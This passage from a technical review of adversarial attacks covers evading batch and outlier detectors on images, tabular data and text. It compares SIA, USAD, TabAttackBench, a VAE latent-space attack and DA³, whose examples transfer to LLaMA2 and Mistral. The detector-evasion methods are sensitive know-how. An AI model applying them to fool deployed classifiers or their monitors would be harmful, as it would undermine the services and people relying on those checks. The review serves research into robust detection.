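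Adversarial examples transfer less well at evading detection than at causing misclassification. SIA examples made on one ResNet-50 fooled a second, the target, 46% of the time. The best single-layer test on the target flagged 19% of 50-image sets but 84% of 100-image sets. Sets of PGD examples tuned to a similar success rate were flagged every time at both sizes. An attacker without access to the target can therefore avoid some detection, but not reliably once the defender has collected 100 images.

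None of these experiments compares SIA's detection rates with those of DeepFool or the original Carlini-Wagner attack. DDN is the closest substitute because it also minimises the L2 norm. SAMMD can probably detect batches from SIA, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, but it may need a different number of images for each.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors have improved most on small batches. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that MMD is mainly sensitive to shifts in the average features, while adversarial images often differ in how widely their features spread. Their detector combines a measure of this spread with a measure of how each image's features vary under noise. The table shows detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255. The adaptive attack is a version of PGD that also minimises the detector's statistic.

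| Detector and attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD, PGD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 83.2% |
| Spread alone, PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread alone, adaptive attack | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| USAD, PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD, adaptive attack | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

The spread measure alone looked perfect until the attack targeted it. Combining the two measures detected the adaptive attack much better, which makes USAD the strongest batch detector among those compared here. The adaptive attack is similar to SIA, but it matches USAD's statistics instead of every layer's features. Zhou and colleagues' table doesn't show how often the adaptive examples still fooled the classifier, so it is hard to judge how much success the attacker gave up to avoid detection.

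*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025), which works on single images, reports almost perfect accuracy on several datasets and attacks without training on any particular attack. Earlier detectors had similar results before anyone designed attacks to evade them.

### Three criteria for success

The attacks rank differently when they must evade detection as well as change the label to succeed. The table combines results from Hosseini and colleagues, at a noise level of 0.1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, with results from Kaya and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50.

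| Criterion | Ordinary attack | Distribution-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| The label changes | Over 99% of images (Carlini-Wagner loss) | Over 99% of images (logit mimicry) |
| The label changes and the image passes a noise test | At most 0.1% of images (Carlini-Wagner loss) | About 97% of images (logit mimicry) |
| The labels change and the whole batch passes SAMMD | No batches of 40 images (DDN) | Nearly all batches of 100 images, with 97% of labels changed (SIA) |

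Kaya and colleagues also tried an older attack that makes each altered image's features resemble those of one natural image. Such images can evade detectors that judge them one at a time, but in most layers the batch tests flagged more than 60% of 100-image sets.

An attacker can also easily avoid a batch test by sending only a few adversarial images among many natural ones. When 80% of a 50-image batch was natural, USAD's detection rate under ordinary PGD fell from 100% to 35%, and SAMMD's fell to 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. The single-image test is therefore more relevant for an attacker who needs only one wrong label, while batch tests matter more for one who has to send many adversarial images to the same service.

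## Experiments on tabular data and text

A change to an image is usually hard to see if its norm is small, but changing a single table entry or a single word in a sentence can produce a combination that never occurs in the data. Some researchers working on tables and text have therefore included the data distribution in their measure of success, which often ranks attacks differently than the plain success rate does.

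### Why norms suit tables badly

A bank's loan table might contain each applicant's income, debt, marital status and type of employment. A common way to prepare such records for a neural network is to rescale each number to between 0 and 1 and turn each category into a one-hot code, a row of zeros with a single 1. With three types of employment, "employed" could be (0, 1, 0) and "self-employed" (1, 0, 0). A switch between them has an L2 length of √2, or about 1.41. Moving income from the lowest value in the table to the highest has a length of only 1, so a common change of job type is larger under the L2 norm than a change across the entire income range.

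Small perturbation budgets also prevent an attack from changing a category. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, an attack can turn (0, 1, 0) into (0.3, 0.7, 0), which doesn't correspond to any type of employment. At any budget below 0.5, rounding to the nearest valid code restores the original category.

Norms ignore correlations as well. Suppose that income and credit limit, measured in standard deviations from their means, have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 0.6 for an average customer has an L2 length of 0.85. Raising one by 0.6 and lowering the other by 0.6 has the same length but produces a much more unusual customer. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

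MD(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − μ) ),

where μ is the average record and V is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The first customer has a distance of 0.62 and the second 2.68. If the features are normally distributed, 95% of customers have a distance below 2.45, so a test with that threshold flags only the second.

### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on eleven tables

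*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner alongside three fixed-budget attacks: FGSM, PGD and BIM (nearly the same as I-FGSM). Eight of the eleven datasets contain only numbers, and three mix numbers and categories: Adult (incomes from census data), COMPAS and Electricity. The targets were logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain fully connected network) and two transformers built for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer.

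The fixed-budget attacks had the most consistent success. They beat DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on Adult and COMPAS, though DeepFool eventually caught up with them on the two wine-quality datasets. FGSM did as well as PGD on several numerical datasets. Carlini-Wagner reached nearly 100% success on three of the four Electricity models but sometimes barely beat random noise on the numerical datasets.

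Carlini-Wagner probably performed poorly largely because of its settings. The benchmark allowed ten optimisation steps in each of ten rounds of the search for c, whereas the original attack used up to 10,000 steps per round. BIM was also sensitive to tuning. On one dataset, its success rate on FT-Transformer fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew, but using more, smaller steps removed the drop.

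The success formula also counts every wrong label as a success, including errors the model made before the attack. Logistic regression had 63.7% accuracy on the Higgs dataset, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of about 36%.

*TabAttackBench* describes DeepFool as less efficient on the wine data because it needed a higher ε, but DeepFool's ε is an L2 length and FGSM's is an L-infinity limit. With eleven features, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows an L2 length of up to 0.99, about the same as the L2 budget of 1 at which DeepFool did well.

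### Distance, changed features and outliers

The benchmark's most relevant measures of the altered records are proximity (the average L2 distance from the original), sparsity (the share of features changed), and deviation (the share of altered records that a Mahalanobis test flags as outliers). Lower is better for all three.

On Adult, Carlini-Wagner moved records by an average of 0.00 to 0.13, depending on the model, and DeepFool by 0.30 to 0.41. The fixed-budget attacks typically moved them by 0.64 to 1.96. PGD reached 4.42 on the MLP, but with 105 encoded columns, the benchmark's standard budget of 0.3 allows at most 0.3 × √105 = 3.07. The distances therefore apparently come from each model's own best budget, which was 1 in this case.

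On the numerical datasets, the fixed-budget attacks usually changed 80% to 100% of the features, DeepFool changed 17% to 80%, and Carlini-Wagner changed between none and about three-quarters. On the mixed datasets, every attack on the neural networks except PGD left the categorical features almost unchanged. PGD changed about half of the one-hot columns. The paper credits PGD's projection step with handling discrete features, but PGD's random start is a simpler explanation. Nearly all one-hot values are 0, the minimum, so clipping would undo the negative random shifts, about half of the total, and leave the rest. If so, these experiments provide little evidence about deliberate attacks on categories.

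The table gives the range of outlier rates across the four models.

| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | About 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |
| house_16H | Nearly 100% | 38–74% | 36–65% |
| jm1 | 100% | 52–83% | 16–78% |

The rankings by success and by deviation are therefore almost opposite. The fixed-budget attacks changed the most labels but produced the most outliers, while Carlini-Wagner had the least reliable success and the lowest outlier rates on these datasets. Exceptions included the breast-cancer data, where even DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner had outlier rates of 67% to 93%, and the phoneme data, where BIM's rate fell to 11% for TabTransformer.

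Neither minimum-norm attack uses the data distribution, so their lower outlier rates probably come from shorter perturbations. Comparing the attacks at equal L2 length would show whether direction also matters, but the benchmark did not do this. Carlini-Wagner's figures also include failed attacks. Against logistic regression on the phoneme data, it changed no features and so received the best possible distance, zero. On COMPAS, it hardly changed the records, yet 6% to 9% were outliers, so some of the original records probably were too.

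*TabAttackBench* combines these three measures with a fourth, the size of the changes relative to each feature's usual spread, and concludes that DeepFool best balances success and small changes. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. Lower values are better here, so one excellent result can hide several bad ones. For example, scores of 0.05, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have a harmonic mean of 0.16 but an ordinary average of 0.46. The separate measures make DeepFool's good balance plausible, but the combined score adds little support.

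### Searching inside an autoencoder

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) avoids one-hot distances by searching in the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE). An encoder network compresses each record into a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder turns that list back into a record. The encoder outputs a normal distribution for z instead of a single point, which helps nearby points decode to similar records. In this paper, z has 8 or 16 numbers. The decoder outputs a probability for every category and the method picks the most likely one, so an altered record always contains valid categories.

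Training minimises

L = numerical error + categorical error + β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I)) + classification error,

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution. The KL term keeps the latent space smooth. The classification term trains a small classifier on z, so that the compressed record keeps information about its class.

The attack on a record x with label y then works as follows:

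1. Encode x as the mean of its latent distribution, z, and start with a perturbation δ of zero.
2. Decode z + δ into an altered record x′ and compute the target classifier's logits.
3. Change δ by a gradient step that reduces λ · max(m(x′) + κ, 0) + ‖δ‖².
4. Repeat until δ stops changing or the attack has taken 300 steps, then decode the final record.

This is the Carlini-Wagner margin loss with κ = 0, and δ now measures movement in the latent space. The loss contains no density term. The attack is distribution-aware because it searches the latent space and because of how He, Stevens and colleagues score it.

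The attack also differs from Carlini-Wagner in fixing λ at 1 instead of searching for a value, so the optimiser can converge without reaching a distant boundary, as Carlini-Wagner does when c is too small. In a test on Adult, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased success from 52% to 67% and nearly doubled the latent distance. Searching for λ separately for each record might therefore find more adversarial examples.

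### The in-distribution success rate

The in-distribution success rate, or IDSR, lowers the attack success rate (ASR) according to how many altered records are outliers:

IDSR = ASR × (1 − outlier rate).

In an invented example, an attack with 95% success and 60% outliers scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 38%, while one with 70% success and 5% outliers scores 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%. The second attack ranks higher although it changes fewer labels. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) similarly multiplied the success rate for images by the share of adversarial images that a detector missed.

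The product equals the true share of successful, in-distribution records only if successes and failures are equally likely to be outliers. With 70% success and 30% outliers, the product is 49%, but the true share could be anywhere from 40%, if every outlier is a success, to 70%, if every outlier is a failed attack. Counting the records that pass both tests would avoid the problem.

The outlier test also favours the latent attack. It measures the Mahalanobis distance in the latent space of the same autoencoder that the attack uses, so it can miss anything unusual that the autoencoder doesn't represent. The published formula also wrongly compares this distance with the chi-squared critical value instead of its square root, which makes the threshold 15.5 instead of 3.9 for eight latent dimensions. If the code does the same, the test is far too lenient. Its outlier rates can't be compared with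 those in *TabAttackBench*, which tests the records themselves.

### Results on six datasets

He, Stevens and colleagues compared their attack with FGSM and PGD, which perturb the original features, and with two other attacks in the same latent space. PGD-VAE runs PGD on the latent vector z. DeltaZ multiplies each number in z by a learned factor and works only with two classes. They attacked an MLP, a TabTransformer and a soft decision tree, which sends each record down several branches with learned probabilities.

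Each cell in the table gives the ASR followed by the IDSR, in per cent. "Latent" is the new attack.

| Dataset | MLP, PGD | MLP, latent | Soft tree, PGD | Soft tree, latent | TabTransformer, PGD | TabTransformer, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8 / 20.8 | 51.0 / 42.6 | 81.8 / 17.4 | 49.4 / 43.8 | 76.6 / 13.4 | 29.0 / 26.4 |
| Phishing websites | 96.8 / 0.0 | 98.0 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 0.0 | 74.4 / 68.4 | 99.8 / 0.0 | 97.0 / 80.6 |
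| German credit | 89.5 / 70.4 | 9.4 / 9.4 | 95.4 / 32.5 | 11.1 / 11.1 | 87.8 / 69.4 | 13.4 / 12.8 |
| Electricity | 62.6 / 62.6 | 80.2 / 77.8 | 61.8 / 61.8 | 88.8 / 84.8 | 61.8 / 61.8 | 82.8 / 81.0 |
| Pen-drawn digits | 85.4 / 85.0 | 90.8 / 85.8 | 85.0 / 84.8 | 53.8 / 51.4 | 73.2 / 73.0 | 97.4 / 89.0 |
| Forest cover | 95.0 / 0.0 | 88.7 / 56.7 | 99.8 / 0.0 | 93.0 / 62.4 | 90.5 / 6.8 | 99.0 / 72.6 |

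The latent attack has a higher ASR than PGD in 7 of the 18 cases but a higher IDSR in 14. Its advantage is largest on the phishing and forest-cover data, where nearly all of PGD's records are outliers. But the paper's claim that latent attacks consistently stay closer to the data is too strong, because PGD's outlier rate on Electricity and the pen-drawn digits is at most 0.5%, lower than the latent attack's.

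Searching in the latent space also does not prevent outliers by itself. Against the MLP on Adult, PGD-VAE produced 79.4% outliers and the new attack 16.5%, although both used the same autoencoder. On the phishing data, the rates were 77.4% and 17.8%. The minimum-norm objective probably accounts for much of the difference, because the new attack penalises every increase in latent distance, while PGD-VAE can use its whole budget. The new attack had the highest IDSR of the latent methods in 11 of the 18 cases.

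Neither DeepFool nor the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack was a baseline. Both had lower outlier rates than PGD on most tables in *TabAttackBench*, so the new attack's lead over them might be smaller than its lead over PGD. Running Carlini-Wagner on the original features with the same outlier test would show how much the latent space contributes.

The method failed on the German credit data, which contains only 1,000 records. The autoencoder restored 74% of the categories correctly there, against more than 95% on the other datasets with categories. No latent attack succeeded more than 18.1% of the time, and with so few labels changed, the low outlier rates were of little use. On other datasets, reconstruction errors could raise the attack's success rate, since decoding a record can change its label before the search begins. A control that decodes each record with δ = 0 would measure this effect.

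The latent attack is also poor at limiting how many features it changes, because each latent number affects several of them. Against the MLP on Adult, it changed an average of 4.7 of the 12 features. Adding a penalty on the total size of the changes lowered that average only to about 4.6, while cutting the success rate from 51% to 29%.

### A distribution-aware attack on text

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner can't be applied directly to a sentence because word choices are discrete. Text attacks usually swap words or alter characters until the label flips. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DA³*, found that the classifier is often less confident about the resulting examples, and that their internal representations often lie further from the training data. In one dataset, the highest class probability was below 0.6 for most examples from BERT-Attack, which picks replacement words with the language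 model BERT, and above 0.9 for most original sentences.

DA³, originally called DALA, tries to reduce both differences. It fine-tunes a language model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The model learns to fill in hidden words while minimising

L = e^(p_y) / (e^(p_y) + e^(p_w)) + log MD,

where p_y and p_w are the classifier's probabilities for the correct and wrong labels, and MD is the Mahalanobis distance of the altered sentence's representation from the training data. The first term makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label, much as a higher κ does. The second pulls the sentence towards the training data. To attack a sentence, DA³ replaces its most influential words one at a time, stopping when the label changes or it reaches a limit of 40% of the words.

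The success measure is the non-detectable attack success rate, or NASR:

NASR = 1 − (failed attacks + successful attacks that a detector flags) / all attacks.

NASR counts each example directly, unlike IDSR. If 90 of 100 attacks change the label and a detector flags 30 of those 90, NASR is 60%. Wang, Dong and colleagues calculate it separately for a confidence test and a Mahalanobis test, so each score requires an example to pass only one test.

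The table shows white-box results on BERT for three of the six attacks. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the NASR under the confidence test, in per cent. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and DeepWordBug changes spellings.

| Dataset and task | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | DA³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 95.2 / 53.5 | 81.9 / 57.6 | 77.2 / 54.2 |
| CoLA, grammatical acceptability | 97.6 / 95.6 | 91.3 / 88.8 | 96.6 / 93.7 |
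| RTE, whether one sentence implies another | 98.0 / 68.7 | 94.0 / 79.6 | 98.5 / 72.1 |
| MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same | 96.7 / 58.4 | 88.6 / 72.4 | 99.2 / 74.9 |

On SST-2, TextFooler has the highest success rate of the three but the lowest NASR. DA³ is clearly better than TextFooler at avoiding detection on MRPC, but the much simpler DeepWordBug beats DA³ on SST-2 and RTE. When the target is RoBERTa, a related language model, DA³ has the highest NASR under the confidence test on three of the four datasets.

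The ablations support the confidence term more than the distance term. Removing the confidence term raised the success rate on SST-2 from 77.2% to 98.3%, but the detector caught 52% of the successful examples instead of 30%, so NASR fell from 54.2% to 47.3%. On the other three datasets, NASR changed by less than two percentage points. Removing the distance term on SST-2 raised NASR under the Mahalanobis test from 75.1% to 80.8%, because the attack succeeded more often.

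### Transfer to larger language models

Wang, Dong and colleagues also tested the adversarial examples made on BERT against two larger models from 2023, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, and averaged the results over five prompts. The table gives plain success rates.

| Dataset | LLaMA2-7B, best other attack | LLaMA2-7B, DA³ | Mistral-7B, best other attack | Mistral-7B, DA³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 26.6% | 29.4% | 29.0% | 33.7% |
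| CoLA | 61.2% | 58.5% | 66.2% | 66.1% |
| RTE | 25.0% | 29.0% | 33.2% | 36.0% |
| MRPC | 15.5% | 17.9% | 34.6% | 35.3% |

DA³ transferred best on three of the four datasets, but never by more than five percentage points. Under the confidence test on LLaMA2-7B, its NASR was 28.7% on SST-2, 53.4% on CoLA, 24.3% on RTE and 12.2% on MRPC. BERT-Attack was usually the strongest competitor, and the paper suggests that attacks built on BERT transfer well because the language models learned from similar text. The ablations cover only white-box attacks, so they don't show whether matching the data distribution improves transfer.

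Some attacks counted as successes may also have changed the correct label, so that the model's new prediction is right. In one CoLA example, DA³ changes "The car was driven by John to Maine" to "The car was amounted by John to Maine", and BERT correctly labels the altered sentence unacceptable. Human judges assessed 50 pairs each from SST-2 and MRPC but none from CoLA, the dataset with the highest transfer rates. Their majority labels matched the original label for 68% of the altered examples on both datasets, compared with 74% and 76% for the unaltered ones.

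NASR also depends on the detector. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) introduces LAROUSSE, which replaces the Mahalanobis distance with a measure that doesn't assume normally distributed data, and reports better detection. LAROUSSE might therefore detect an attack that passes the Mahalanobis test.

Newer text attacks have higher raw success rates. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports transfer rates close to 100% on film reviews against three types of classifier. The genetic algorithm in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, an earlier BERT-based attack, cut it to 27.6%. But the genetic algorithm changed 21% of the words, compared with 13% for BAE. Neither accuracy figure measures how many altered texts a detector would catch.
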